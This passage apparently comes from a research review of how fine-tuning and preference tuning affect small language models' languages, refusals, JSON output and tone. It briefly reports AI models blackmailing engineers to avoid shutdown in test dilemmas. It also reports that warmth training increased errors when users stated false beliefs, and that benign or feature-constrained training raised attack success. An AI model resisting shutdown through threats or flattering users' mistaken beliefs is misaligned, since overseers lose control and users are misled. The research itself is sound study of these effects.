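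After MPO, Llama's average score in the six other languages fell from 45.35 to 44.67 on a multilingual MMLU and rose from 40.13 to 44.67 on MGSM, while its English scores fell by less than a point or stayed the same. Gemma 2 9B showed a similar pattern. This is the best evidence here that safety training can leave multilingual ability intact, but each figure is an average over six languages, so a gain in Chinese could hide a loss in Bengali.

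### Training that changes only cases like its own

Safety training can also fail to generalize to cases the developer wants it to cover. A released Olmo model with 32 billion parameters gave no harmful answers to the original English prompts in Neuwinger and colleagues' benchmark, but attacks succeeded 13.7% of the time when the prompts were translated. Brito and colleagues found similar differences between groups of people. The largest Qwen3 model they tested resisted 31% of attacks aimed at Black people but only 7% to 8% of the same kinds of attacks aimed at people with mental or physical disabilities. They attribute this to safety training that covers some groups much more than others, which is plausible, but they did not have the training data to check.

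Pyatkin and colleagues tested this kind of narrowness by varying the constraints their models trained on. In one experiment, they trained a model to keep its responses under a limit of 20 to 40 sentences and tested it with limits of 1 to 20. Models trained on such shifted ranges did consistently worse than those trained on the range in the test. Training on a wider range that included the test values worked as well as training on the exact range, and often better. In another experiment, they left out one category of constraint at a time. Leaving out length limits or keywords lowered IFEval scores the most. Leaving out changes of case or formatting rules made little difference, so training on the other categories was mostly enough for those skills.

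The layout of the training conversations also mattered. Training a 7-billion-parameter Qwen chat model on constraints stated in the original request raised its IFBench score for such requests from 31.3 to 45.9. Training it only on follow-up messages that asked it to rewrite an earlier answer raised the score to just 34.7, while a mixture of both raised it to 54.8. A developer whose users sometimes ask for JSON in a second message should probably include some such messages in the training pairs.

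All these remedies widen the training data. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) found that training on something rather different from the target can also help. It used older versions of Claude, Anthropic's models, which are far larger than the small models discussed here. Earlier tests had put AI models in fictional dilemmas, and some had blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down. Training Claude directly on cases like those in the test improved its score on the test but not its behaviour in separate audits. Training it to give people good advice about their own ethical dilemmas cut its misbehaviour on the test to about zero, even though Claude never faced the dilemma itself in those examples. Documents explaining how Claude should behave and why, and stories about AIs behaving well, also helped.

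Nobody has shown that the same trick works for something as mechanical as JSON, or in a model with 2 billion parameters.

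## Experiments that train a language or a tone

Fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals even when the training data is unrelated to safety, and the size of the effect can depend on the language of the data. Hawkins and colleagues studied this in six chat models: Gemma 3 (1 and 4 billion parameters), Llama 3.2 (1 and 3 billion) and Qwen3 (0.6 and 4 billion).

### The same harmless data in nine languages

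They used Google's Gemini to write 1,000 ordinary requests with answers, and checked by hand that none involved safety. They then translated the set into Chinese, Danish, Greek, Hindi, Irish, Portuguese, Spanish and Tagalog to change the language while keeping the content nearly constant. Irish was the main exception. Native speakers checked a tenth of each translation and found 17% of the Irish examples inaccurate, compared with at most 2% in any other language.

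Hawkins and colleagues used SFT with LoRA, so the results may not carry over to preference tuning. They trained each model in each language with three seeds, for either one or three passes through the data, which produced 324 models. The six original models and 27 trained with a different LoRA setting bring the total to 357.

Each model responded to SORRY-Bench's 440 harmful requests in English, and models tuned in another language also responded to a translation into that language. For three of the smallest models, the table gives the percentage of requests each complied with before training and after one pass through the training data.

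| Model | Tuned in | English requests: before | English requests: after | Requests in tuning language: before | Requests in tuning language: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | English | 30.2 | 65.5 | – | – |
| Gemma 3 1B | Portuguese | 30.2 | 72.0 | 17.7 | 60.3 |
| Gemma 3 1B | Hindi | 30.2 | 76.8 | 16.6 | 42.0 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | English | 34.5 | 38.4 | – | – |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Portuguese | 34.5 | 49.5 | 13.2 | 25.8 |
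| Llama 3.2 1B | Hindi | 34.5 | 50.5 | 23.0 | 13.7 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | English | 83.2 | 69.8 | – | – |
| Qwen3 0.6B | Portuguese | 83.2 | 72.5 | 65.7 | 43.0 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | Hindi | 83.2 | 36.5 | 42.3 | 4.8 |

All three tuned versions of Gemma 3 1B, including the one tuned in English, complied with more than twice as many harmful English requests as before tuning, so the change of language can't be the whole cause. Language mattered more for Llama 3.2 1B, whose compliance rose by 4 points after tuning on English data and by 16 points after tuning on the same data in Hindi.

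The largest relative rise was in a bigger model, Gemma 3 4B, which complied with four times as many harmful requests in Portuguese after training in Portuguese as it had before. The versions of this model tuned in languages other than English generally complied with fewer harmful English requests than the original did. A developer who tested only in English would probably have concluded that the training made the model safer.

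Part of such a rise could come from the models writing the language better. Before training, they usually complied less in other languages than in English, perhaps because they wrote those languages badly. A model that learns to write better Portuguese can also write better answers to harmful requests in Portuguese. This doesn't explain the result for Gemma 3 1B, which after training complied with harmful requests far more often in English too, while its compliance with harmless requests barely changed.

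Scores on TinyMMLU, the 100-question knowledge test, had no consistent relationship with compliance. The two tended to rise together in Gemma 3 1B. In Llama 3.2 1B, compliance rose as TinyMMLU scores fell, and in both Qwen models and Gemma 3 4B, compliance generally fell while TinyMMLU scores held steady or rose. The amount of internal change did not reliably predict the change in compliance either. In five of the six models, English data changed the internal separation of harmful from harmless requests the most, yet the English-tuned versions often stayed closest to their original compliance.

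Cutting the scaling factor on LoRA's added weights to a quarter reduced the effect but did not remove it. With English data, Gemma 3 1B then complied with 44.1% of harmful requests instead of 65.5%.

### Why the smallest Qwen model may not have become safer

Qwen3 0.6B complied with fewer harmful requests after nearly every kind of training. The training data contained only ordinary requests, so it is hard to see why the model would have become more cautious. It also complied less with harmless requests, as one would expect if its answers had got worse in general, and SORRY-Bench counts gibberish as refusal. When Hawkins and colleagues extended training to five passes, compliance often dropped to zero across the models, which they attributed to collapse.

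Degradation still seems the likelier explanation, although Qwen3 0.6B's TinyMMLU score did not fall and the model predicted English text better than before. A model can pick the right letter on a multiple-choice test, or predict text that someone else wrote, without being able to write a coherent answer. Reading a sample of the answers should settle the question.

A third possible cause is a change in output language. Hawkins and colleagues noticed that models sometimes answered English requests in the language they had been tuned on, and that smaller models did so more often. They judged this to be rare but did not count how often it happened. A grader that expects English could easily mark a Hindi answer as a failure to comply, which might account for some of the apparent safety.

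### Preference tuning in many languages

Preference tuning in several languages at once seems to cause a smaller loss of ability, at least on multiple-choice tests. The studies below train models to give better answers in every language, so they don't show whether a developer can change one language without affecting the others.

In *CONGRAD*, Li, Vu and colleagues (2026) tuned Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B on 100 prompts in each of ten languages. Each model generated four answers to each prompt and scored them itself, and the best and worst became a preference pair. Training ran for five rounds, using DPO with a length penalty.

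Pairs from different languages can pull the parameters in opposite directions. ConGrad, the filtering method, looks for this in the gradients, which give the direction of each pull. If the gradient $g$ for one language conflicts with the gradient $G'$ for another, so that $g\cdot G' < 0$, the method removes the conflicting part:

$$g \leftarrow g - \frac{g\cdot G'}{\lVert G'\rVert^2}\,G'$$

For example, suppose a model had two parameters, with a German gradient of (1, 2) and a Japanese gradient of (1, −1). Their dot product is −1, so the German gradient becomes (1.5, 1.5), which no longer opposes the Japanese one. ConGrad adds up the corrected gradients for all ten languages. From the second round on, it keeps the half of each language's pairs that agree best with the total.

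GPT-4o rated the tuned Gemma above the original in up to 69.2% of comparisons with filtering, against 59.5% without it. Gemma models trained separately on each language won only 38.1% of comparisons with the original after five rounds, even though each had trained on as many prompts as the multilingual model.

The paper reports no significant alignment tax. After five rounds with ConGrad, Gemma's average rose from 38.88 to 39.18 on Global MMLU, which uses human-checked translations, and from 62.85 to 63.38 on ARC, a set of school science questions. Llama's averages changed by less than a quarter of a point.

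That result depends on the choice of pairs. Gemma's Global MMLU average fell to 36.40 when Li and colleagues kept the pairs with the smallest gap between the two self-assigned scores, and rose to 42.48 when they kept those with the largest gap. A loss in one language could also go unnoticed in an average over ten. The researchers did not test refusals or count how often a model answered in the wrong language.

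*CroCo* (Zhang, Basirat and Elliott, 2026) directly compared DPO with SFT on a 3-billion-parameter Aya model and EuroLLM-9B, using 20,000 prompts in each of seven European languages. For DPO, the model wrote 64 answers to each prompt and a reward model scored them. The highest-scoring answer was the preferred one, and an answer scoring about two standard deviations below the average was the rejected one. The table gives the range of score changes, in points, across the seven languages on tests of knowledge, reading and grammar.

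| Training in all seven languages | Aya, 3B | EuroLLM-9B |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on translated answers | −11.3 to −3.8 | −9.9 to −3.8 |
| SFT on the model's own best answers | −10.5 to −4.5 | −2.7 to +5.0 |
| DPO on pairs of the model's own answers | −0.5 to +0.6 | −1.3 to +1.2 |

DPO clearly kept more than SFT. The smaller model still lost at least 4.5 points in every language after SFT on its own answers. However, the comparison is seriously weakened because SFT used a learning rate 40 times as high as DPO's, so some of the difference may come from the size of the parameter updates.

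The DPO-trained Aya improved at open-ended answers, but the size of the improvement depends on the judge. One judge preferred it to the original in all seven languages, with win rates of 55.5% to 66.3%. A second judge gave it a win rate of at most 54.9% and slightly preferred the original in Danish and English.

### Training on Spanish and losing English maths

A model can also use the wrong language inside the JSON it returns. *When the API Speaks the Wrong Language* (Chauhan, Butler and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a Spanish speaker who asks to add "pan sin gluten" to an order. The model calls the right function but fills in "gluten-free bread", which a system that expects Spanish will reject.

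One study trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on Spanish tool calls, with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). GRPO is a reinforcement learning method that compares several answers to the same prompt and makes the better ones more likely. The study then checked general ability with MGSM, a multilingual maths test.

| Training | Values in the user's language | Calls fully correct | MGSM, English | MGSM, Spanish | MGSM, Japanese |
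|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.3 | 32.3 | 70.8 | 75.2 | 62.0 |
| GRPO | 74.0 | 55.3 | 70.4 | 74.0 | 64.4 |
| SFT, then GRPO | 79.3 | 61.3 | 65.6 | 74.4 | 60.0 |
| SFT | 79.1 | 67.4 | 62.2 | 76.8 | 57.2 |

The English maths score fell by 8.6 points after SFT but stayed about the same under GRPO. The score in Spanish, the training language, rose slightly after SFT, and the French and Bengali scores each changed by 2 points or less. With 250 problems per language, the English drop is about two standard errors if the two runs are treated as independent.

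The more a method improved the tool calls, the more it lowered English maths scores, and GRPO improved the calls least. The table therefore doesn't show that GRPO does less harm to maths for the same improvement in tool calls. Elsewhere the paper reports 66.9% correct calls for GRPO, without explaining the difference from 55.3%. If the model tested on maths is the one that scored 66.9%, the case for GRPO is much stronger.

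### Scoring the answer and its language separately

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Post-Training Change in Multilingual Reasoning?*, scored each response on whether the answer was correct, whether the visible reasoning was in the requested language, and whether it finished without looping or running out of space. They gave 70 competition maths problems to Qwen3-4B, 16 times each. These are its average scores across Chinese, Spanish, French, Arabic and Russian, in per cent.

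| Qwen3-4B | Correct | In the requested language | Failed to finish |
|---|---|---|---|
| As released | 76.2 | 39.8 | 4.7 |
| After SFT in six languages | 61.4 | 99.4 | 21.1 |
| Then RL rewarding correctness only | 60.5 | 8.7 | 0.3 |
| Then RL rewarding correctness and language | 60.1 | 99.8 | 0.5 |

The last two models are about equally good at maths but differ greatly in their output language. A test that checks only the final number would rate them the same. The released model's maths score in French also doesn't reflect the language it reasons in. It solved 92.9% of the problems in at least one of its 16 attempts, but never with its reasoning in French.

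The first version of the language reward was $0.7C + 0.3\ell$, where $C$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, and $\ell$ measures from 0 to 1 how much of the reasoning is in the requested language. This gives a wrong answer a reward of 0.3 if all its reasoning is in the requested language, and wrong answers received 44% to 82% of all the reward. The second version, $C(0.7 + 0.3\ell)$, gives no reward unless the answer is correct.

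Li and colleagues found that SFT on English alone reduced a model's accuracy in English about as much as SFT on six languages. On their measure of English accuracy, the released model scored 86.2%, the six-language model 74.1% and the English-only model 74.5%. Five models that each trained on a single other language scored between 73.7% and 76.2%. The loss therefore seems to come from this kind of SFT rather than from the new languages, although each run used one seed and the training sets differed in size.

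The SFT model also learned a rather narrow language behaviour. In French, Chinese, Spanish and Arabic, it learned to match the language of the problem but not to follow an explicit request for that language. Given an English problem and an instruction to reason in French, the released model never complied, and the SFT model complied 0.8% of the time. Requests for Chinese, Spanish and Arabic succeeded at most 2.5% of the time, but the SFT model followed requests for Russian 94.2% of the time.

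### Losses in particular languages under reinforcement learning

GRPO preserved English maths ability in the tool-use study, but a much larger study shows that it does not always do so. In *GRPO Beyond English*, Dobler, Scozzafava and colleagues (2026) trained nine models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on logic and maths puzzles, in each of 11 languages separately and in all of them together. They rewarded correct answers and gave a bonus for reasoning either in English or in the language of the prompt.

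Most of the side effects were good. Training in Spanish improved performance on French puzzles nearly as much as training in French did. Averaged over the nine models, training in each language improved performance on puzzles in every other language, including kinds of puzzle the models had not practised.

The released chat version of Qwen3-4B improved by 1 point on easy maths in the language it was trained on, but on hard maths it lost 15.7 points in that language and 20.7 points in others, averaged over the 11 training languages. On the same hard maths comparisons, the 1.7-billion-parameter version lost 12.0 and 14.3 points. Including only English prompts in training mostly prevented these losses, and mixing all 11 languages helped less. The pretrained versions of the same models improved on hard maths, probably because they had so little skill at it to lose.

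Released Qwen3 models trained on Swahili or Telugu did much worse on puzzles with English content but kept their performance in the training language, so a developer who tested only that language would have missed the drop. Training in the other nine languages did not have this effect.

Dobler and colleagues left out the KL penalty that normally keeps a model close to its reference, and they suggest that including one could reduce the losses. Chauhan and colleagues included one, which might help explain why their model could still do maths in English, although the two studies also differ in models, tasks and languages. Dobler and colleagues used a single seed for each run, so the exact size of each loss is uncertain.

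They also measured which language the models reasoned in. With the bonus for matching the prompt, models trained in one language used it 94.9% of the time when tested in it. The training also affected responses to prompts in other languages, where the models used the training language 51.0% of the time and the prompt's language only 35.0%.

### Which studies measured output language

The table sets out what each of these studies tested.

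| Study | Training | Output language | Ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hawkins and colleagues | SFT on harmless data | Noticed some wrong-language answers, no count | TinyMMLU; the main test was compliance, a tendency |
| Li and colleagues (ConGrad) | DPO in ten languages | Not measured separately | Global MMLU, ARC |
| Zhang and colleagues (CroCo) | DPO and SFT in seven languages | Not measured separately | Knowledge, reading and grammar tests |
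| Chauhan and colleagues | SFT and GRPO on Spanish tool calls | Language of the values in each call | MGSM |
| Li and colleagues (Qwen3 reasoning) | SFT and RL on maths | Language of the visible reasoning | Competition maths |
| Dobler and colleagues | GRPO on puzzles | Language of the visible reasoning | Puzzles, MGSM and harder maths |

Neither DPO study measures output language separately, so the developer can't tell from their good results on ability whether a model tuned this way still answers French questions in French.

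### Training a model to sound warm

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025), in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, found that training a model's tone changed what it said as well as how it said it.

They took 1,617 real conversations with chatbots and rewrote each of the 3,667 responses to be warmer while keeping its meaning. They then used SFT to train five models on the rewritten conversations: Llama 3.1 with 8 and 70 billion parameters, Mistral Small, Qwen2.5 with 32 billion, and GPT-4o. To confirm that the models' warmth had changed, they used GPT-2, an older language model, to measure how much more likely each model's text was to follow "The friend said" than "The stranger said".

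The warm models made more mistakes on all four tests. Error rates rose by 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on common misconceptions, 5.2 on requests to promote conspiracy theories and 4.9 on trivia. Ibrahim and colleagues estimate an average rise of 7.4 points. Their abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, so someone who reads only the abstract may expect a larger effect on plain questions than the paper found.

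The effect grew when the user was wrong or upset. In some tests, the researchers added a false belief to the prompt, such as "I think the answer is London" in a question about the capital of France. On these prompts, the warm models' error rate was 11 percentage points higher than the originals'. When the user expressed sadness but no false belief, the gap was 11.9 points.

Standard benchmarks would have missed nearly all of this. The warm models scored about the same as the originals on MMLU and GSM8K, except that the 8-billion-parameter Llama lost 8.6 points on MMLU. They also refused the harmful requests in AdvBench about as often as the originals did. The paper did not test other languages, instruction following, or refusals of harmless requests.

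Ibrahim and colleagues also checked whether any fine-tuning would have had the same effect. They rewrote the same responses in a cold, direct style and trained two of the models on those. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower, and were consistently lower than the warm models'. Warm responses were shorter on average, but allowing for length barely changed the result. Telling the models to be warm, without training them, had a similar but weaker and less consistent effect.

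This is good evidence that warmth itself caused the errors, at least in the two models with a cold version, which had 32 and 70 billion parameters. The 8-billion-parameter Llama, the closest to a small model, had no cold version and was the one that lost general knowledge, so its extra errors could come partly from ordinary forgetting. All of the training was SFT, and nobody has yet shown whether DPO on warm and cold pairs would cause the same errors.

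### Positive sentiment and small models

Preference tuning for positive sentiment is one of the earliest demonstrations of DPO, and researchers have mostly used it to compare training methods. *SparsePO* (Christopoulou, Cardenas and colleagues, 2024) followed the set-up of the original DPO experiments, starting from GPT-2 Large (under a billion parameters) already fine-tuned on IMDb film reviews. The researchers used this model to generate two continuations of each review's opening, and a sentiment classifier to label the more positive one as preferred.

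Their method starts from the idea that only some words carry the sentiment. In "the acting was pretty good", the word "good" matters far more than "was". Ordinary DPO adds up the change in log-probability over every token of a response. SparsePO gives each token a learned weight $m_t$, which can be zero:

$$\Delta_m(y) = \sum_t m_t\left[\log \pi_\theta(y_t\mid x, y_{<t}) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t\mid x, y_{<t})\right]$$

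Here $y_t$ is token $t$ and $y_{<t}$ is everything before it. This equals the $\Delta(y)$ of the DPO loss when every weight is 1. SparsePO also weights each token's KL penalty, so it can keep the model's predictions close to the reference model's at some tokens and let them differ more at others.

The sentiment experiment measured how positive the continuations were and how far the model had moved from the reference in KL divergence. SparsePO let the model move much farther than the other methods did, with little or no loss of positivity. Christopoulou and colleagues see this freedom as an advantage because it may make the text more varied. For a developer worried about retention, the larger movement is a reason to test more. The experiment measured KL divergence only on film reviews, so it doesn't show how far the model moved on other kinds of text.

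*SparsePO* tests other abilities in a different experiment, which trained Pythia 1.4B to be helpful and harmless. After DPO, the share of IFEval prompts in which the model followed every instruction fell from 15.0% to 10.5%, a drop of about 24 prompts out of 541. With SparsePO it fell to between 11.3% and 12.4%, depending on the version. Most of the model's reasoning scores were close to zero from the start, so they had little room to fall. The abstract of the 2025 version of the paper says that the method does not compromise reasoning. Neither that claim nor the IFEval result concerns sentiment.

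Very little is known about how sentiment preference tuning affects a model's other behaviour. None of the studies described here trained a small chat model with DPO towards a positive tone and then tested its languages, refusals or instruction following. Yin and colleagues studied sentiment in Gemma-2-2B, but they constrained training through the model's internal features.

The missing experiment would be inexpensive. A developer could write pairs of answers that state the same facts, one cheerful and one neutral, then tune one copy of a small model to prefer the cheerful answers and another the neutral ones. Both copies would then take the same tests in French, on harmful and harmless requests, and on following instructions. The tests should include some questions where the honest answer is bad news, because a cheerful model is most likely to get the facts wrong there.

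## Experiments that control one behaviour through internal features

In the experiments described so far, researchers trained a model and then tested it to see what else had changed. Other researchers try to limit the side effects during training. They look for the parts of a model's internal activity associated with a behaviour, and penalise changes to those parts. They often use a sparse autoencoder to find these parts in a small model.

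### Sparse autoencoders

For each token, every layer of a language model produces a list of numbers called an activation. One number in the list seldom means anything by itself, because the model uses it for many unrelated purposes. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate, much smaller network that rewrites the list as a far longer one in which nearly every entry is zero. *LangFIR* (2026), a paper on steering a model's output language, gives the standard formulas:

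$$\mathbf{f} = \text{ReLU}(W_e\,\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{b}_e), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{x}} = W_d\,\mathbf{f} + \mathbf{b}_d.$$

The first formula encodes the activation $\mathbf{x}$ as features $\mathbf{f}$, using ReLU to set negative values to zero. The second decodes the features into $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$, an approximation of $\mathbf{x}$. Each column of $W_d$ is the direction of one feature, so $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$ is a sum of a few directions, each multiplied by how active its feature is, plus a constant.

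The SAE learns its weights by minimising

$$\lVert \mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}} \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert \mathbf{f} \rVert_1,$$

where the first term measures the copying error and the second adds up the feature activations. Suppose an activation has just two numbers, (3, 3). The SAE could copy it exactly with one feature pointing along (1, 0) and another along (0, 1), each at strength 3, for a total of 6. A single feature pointing along (0.71, 0.71) also does the job, at strength 4.24, so the second term favours it. If both numbers tend to rise together on French text, the SAE has found a French feature.

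Gemma Scope is a public set of sparse autoencoders (SAEs) for every layer of the Gemma 2 models. These SAEs use a variant of ReLU that sets a feature to zero unless its activation exceeds a learned threshold. Yin and colleagues used a Gemma Scope SAE with about 16,000 features, of which fewer than 50 were noticeably active at once.

A person or another language model labels a feature by reading passages on which it is active and guessing what they have in common. The copy of the model's activity built from features is also imperfect, so some of that activity belongs to no feature.

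### How FPO works

Yin and colleagues built an SAE into preference tuning and called the result Feature-level constrained Preference Optimization (FPO). It changes the DPO loss in two ways. It divides each log-probability by the length of the response, and it subtracts a penalty, $\delta$, for changes in the features:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{FPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma(u)\right], \qquad u = \frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x) - \frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x) - \gamma_{\text{ref}} - \delta.$$

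Here $|y|$ is the number of tokens in a response, and $\gamma_{\text{ref}}$ is the same difference between the two responses under the reference model. If $\delta$ were zero, this would be DPO with each response's change measured per token.

To measure feature drift on a response, the method totals each feature's activation over all the tokens, once for the model in training and once for the reference model. It then compares the totals:

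$$D(y) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i\in I_k}\left(\bar c_{\theta,i} - \bar c_{\text{ref},i}\right)^2.$$

The set $I_k$ contains the features among the $k$ most active in either model. Suppose $k$ is 2, and the response is the chatty answer from the earlier JSON example. If a feature for friendly openings drops from 5 to 2 while a feature for JSON stays at 4, the drift is $(9 + 0)/2 = 4.5$.

The penalty combines the drift on both responses:

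$$\delta = \alpha\beta\left(D(y_l) - \text{sg}\left[D(y_w)\right]\right).$$

The coefficient $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty and was 0.5 in the main experiments. The stop-gradient, sg, keeps drift on the preferred response in the loss but blocks its gradient, so training restrains feature drift only on the dispreferred response. Because the penalty is inside $\sigma$, its gradient shrinks with the rest of the loss gradient once the model has learned to separate the pair.

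The reference model never changes, so FPO runs it once over the training data and stores one number per pair for $\gamma_{\text{ref}}$ and the largest feature totals for each response. Penalising KL divergence directly would require the probability of every token in the vocabulary at every position. For Gemma, that is about 262 million numbers for a text of 1,024 tokens. FPO used about 17% less memory than TDPO-2, a version of DPO that calculates the KL divergence.

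As a general training method, FPO performed about as well as DPO. On AlpacaEval 2, the judge preferred the FPO-trained Gemma-2-2B to the DPO-trained one in 50.8% of comparisons, or 51.7% after correcting for length. With 805 prompts the standard error is about 1.8 points, so neither figure differs significantly from 50%.

### Does small feature drift keep KL divergence small?

Yin and colleagues argue that limiting feature drift also limits KL divergence from the reference model. Let $\Delta c$ be the change in the features at one token and $\Delta z$ the change in the logits, the scores that the model converts into token probabilities. The logits come from the final layer's activation through a matrix $W_{\text{out}}$, and the SAE approximates that activation as $W_d$ times the features. So $\Delta z \approx K\Delta c$, where $K = W_{\text{out}}W_d$, and

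$$D_{\text{KL}}(p_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,p_\theta) \;\le\; \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert\Delta z\rVert^2 \;\le\; \tfrac{M^2}{2}\lVert\Delta c\rVert^2.$$

The argument requires that the SAE copy activations accurately, that $K$ not stretch any vector by more than a factor of $M$, and that the change in the logits be small. The paper cites the very low learning rates that are usual in preference tuning, such as $5\times10^{-7}$, in support of the last condition, but its experiment on controlling behaviours used a rate 40 times as high.

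That mismatch is less serious than it seems, because the first inequality holds for logit changes of any size. This is because the function that turns logits into log-probabilities has a curvature of at most ½ in any direction. The accuracy condition is harder to meet. A change in the part of the activation that the SAE fails to reconstruct can change the output without changing any feature, and larger updates may produce activations that the SAE reconstructs less accurately.

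The quantity in the proof also differs from the one in the loss. The proof sums the squared changes at each token, across all features. FPO totals each feature over the whole response before comparing, and uses only the most active features. If a feature rises by 3 at one token and falls by 3 at another, it adds 18 to the proof's sum and nothing to FPO's penalty. A model could therefore drift a long way without penalty, and the stop-gradient already leaves drift on preferred responses unconstrained.

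Feature drift and KL divergence followed similar patterns across the training methods that Yin and colleagues compared. This supports using the penalty as a rough substitute for KL divergence on the training data, but it is not evidence that the substitute works for French prompts when the model is trained on English JSON.

### The four-domain experiment

Yin and colleagues then tried to control particular behaviours in Gemma-2-2B. For each of four domains, they picked the 50 features that responded most strongly to single tokens from that domain, and checked that the same features were also active on average across its datasets. They trained the model with the constraint switched on for some of these features, and compared it with a model trained with the constraint switched off. (They call this switch β, although it is not the β in the loss, and they give no formula for a constraint on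 selected features.)

| Domain | Features constrained | Measure | Constraint off | Constraint on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | JSON | Correct JSON when asked | 46% | 4% |
| Instruction following | All formats | Correct JSON when asked | 46% | 3% |
| Languages | French | Output in French | 80% | 3% |
| Safety | Safety-related | Attack success | 30% | 80% |
| Safety | Harmful | Attack success | 30% | 5% |
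| Sentiment | Positive | Positive outputs | 65% | 5% |
| Sentiment | Negative | Positive outputs | 65% | 93% |

These effects are very large. The JSON score may rest on only a few dozen IFEval prompts, but a drop from 46% to 4% is very unlikely to be due to chance. The target behaviours clearly changed, which meets the first of the five conditions for selective control, although the paper doesn't separate prompts that resemble the training data from those that don't.

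The next condition concerns closely related behaviours. With the JSON feature constrained, the model still followed 73% of instructions about capitals and 55% of those about highlighting. With the French features constrained, the rate was still 45% for German output and 50% for Italian. The paper describes German and Italian as less affected, but it gives no figures for any of these four behaviours without the constraint. If German had also started at 80%, it would have fallen by 35 points, and few developers would consider it unaffected.

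The experiment provides no evidence about effects in other domains. In a cross-effect matrix, it would fill only the four blocks along the diagonal. It does not show whether constraining the French features changed refusals, or whether constraining the safety features damaged JSON output. The experiment also did not test the constrained models' general ability. This matters most for JSON, since a model that writes nonsense also fails to produce valid JSON, and for the 5% attack success rate, which could reflect broken answers as well as refusals.

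The paper has no arbitrary-feature control, which would have constrained 50 equally active features unrelated to the domain. Its safety and sentiment results are a partial substitute. Constraining safety-related features raised attack success, while constraining harmful features lowered it. Constraining positive and negative sentiment features also moved the output in opposite directions. General damage to the model would be unlikely to produce these opposite effects. JSON and French have no opposite to compare against, so general damage remains a possible explanation for their results.

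The paper reports no error bars and no repeats with other training seeds. The experiment partly meets the first condition, provides some figures on the second, and leaves the other three largely untested.

### Did the constraint remove an ability?

The penalty can only hold features near their values in the reference model. If it works as described, a model trained with its JSON features constrained should be about as good at JSON as it was before training. A score of 4% would then mean that the starting model could hardly produce JSON on request, and that the constraint prevented the improvement to 46% that ordinary training produced. The model would not have lost any ability to produce JSON, and the result would be a fair example of choosing what training changes.

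But perhaps the starting model already scored around 40%. In that case the constrained run removed a skill the model already had, and it isn't obvious how the penalty could do that. Readers could tell which of these two accounts is right from the starting model's scores, but the paper doesn't report them.

The sentiment results are harder to explain as a return to the starting model's behaviour. Constraining positive features left 5% of outputs positive, and constraining negative features left 93% positive. The starting model can't have produced both rates. Training might strengthen both kinds of feature, so that constraining one lets the other dominate, but checking this would require the feature activations before and after training.

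Most of the measures are also tendencies. Only the JSON score measures a capability. (Without an instruction to use JSON, the model never used it, with or without the constraint.)

The experiment differs from the developer's case in a more basic way. She wants JSON to improve while French stays the same, so she would train on JSON pairs while constraining the French features. The experiment constrains French features and measures how far French falls. To be useful for retention, it would have to show that the constrained behaviour stayed at its starting level and that the trained one still improved.

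### Finding the right features, and what suppressing them does

Features chosen for their activity on French text can easily be just as active on Italian. Work on removing knowledge from models offers a better way to choose. *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025) searched Gemma-2-2B for features linked to bioweapons. It counted how often each feature was active on text to forget and on related text to keep, discarded any feature active on more than a tiny share of the text to keep, and ranked the rest. *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (2024) tested for damage directly, accepting a set of features only if suppressing them reduced the model's correct MMLU answers by no more than zero, one or two. A developer could apply either rule to FPO, with German and Italian as the text to keep.

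Some features seem fairly specific to one language. *Unveiling Language-Specific Features in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) suppressed the two most language-specific features for each of several languages. The models became much worse at predicting text in the language whose features were suppressed, with a far smaller effect on other languages. In Gemma 2 2B, suppressing several French features together did more damage to French than the sum of their separate effects, but the other languages tested showed no such extra damage.

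Even a specific feature may control only what the model writes. *Sparse Autoencoder Feature Unlearning is Shallow* found that suppressing a single French feature in Gemma 3 stopped the model from writing French but left its understanding of French and its MMLU score intact. If the features in the FPO experiment work the same way, a model that writes French 3% of the time may still read it well. The unlearning paper raises the possibility that fine-tuning is equally shallow but did not test it.

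### Which features preference tuning uses

Ferrao, van der Lende and colleagues (2025), in *The Anatomy of Alignment*, used an SAE to see what a model learns from ordinary preference data. They froze Gemma-2-2B's chat version and trained a small add-on, called an adapter, at one layer. At each token, the adapter reads the activation $\mathbf{x}$ and outputs a list $\mathbf{v}$ that says which SAE features to strengthen, weaken or leave alone. The SAE's decoder turns this list into a correction:

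$$\mathbf{x}_{\text{steered}} = \mathbf{x} + \text{Decoder}(\mathbf{v}).$$

They trained the adapter on UltraFeedback, a large set of general preference pairs, using SimPO, a method related to DPO that needs no reference model. Everything the adapter learned had to pass through labelled features, so they could count the features it used. A language model sorted the features by their labels into style (lists, punctuation, markup), alignment (honesty, ethics, safety) and everything else. Its sorting agreed moderately with human labels.

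The adapter raised the share of active features that concerned style by 155% and lowered the share that concerned alignment by 44%. To see which mattered, Ferrao and colleagues switched off its changes to one group at a time. Training had reduced the preference loss from 6.99 to 2.58. The loss rose only to 2.63 without the changes to 11,143 alignment features, but to 5.12 without the changes to 15,391 style features, which removed more than half of the improvement. Each style feature affected the loss about 37 times as much as each alignment feature in this model, and about 6 times as much in the larger, 9-billion-parameter Gemma.

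This fits Lambert's description of preference tuning as mostly a change of style. It also gives the JSON developer a reason to check tone and formatting early, since a few thousand general preference pairs could change the features her JSON training depends on.

The side effects on the 2-billion-parameter model were severe.

| Gemma-2-2B chat model | Preference loss | GSM8K | MMLU | AlpacaEval 2 |
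|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 6.99 | 53.45 | 30.11 | 8.48 |
| With adapter | 2.58 | 7.05 | 41.95 | 0.98 |
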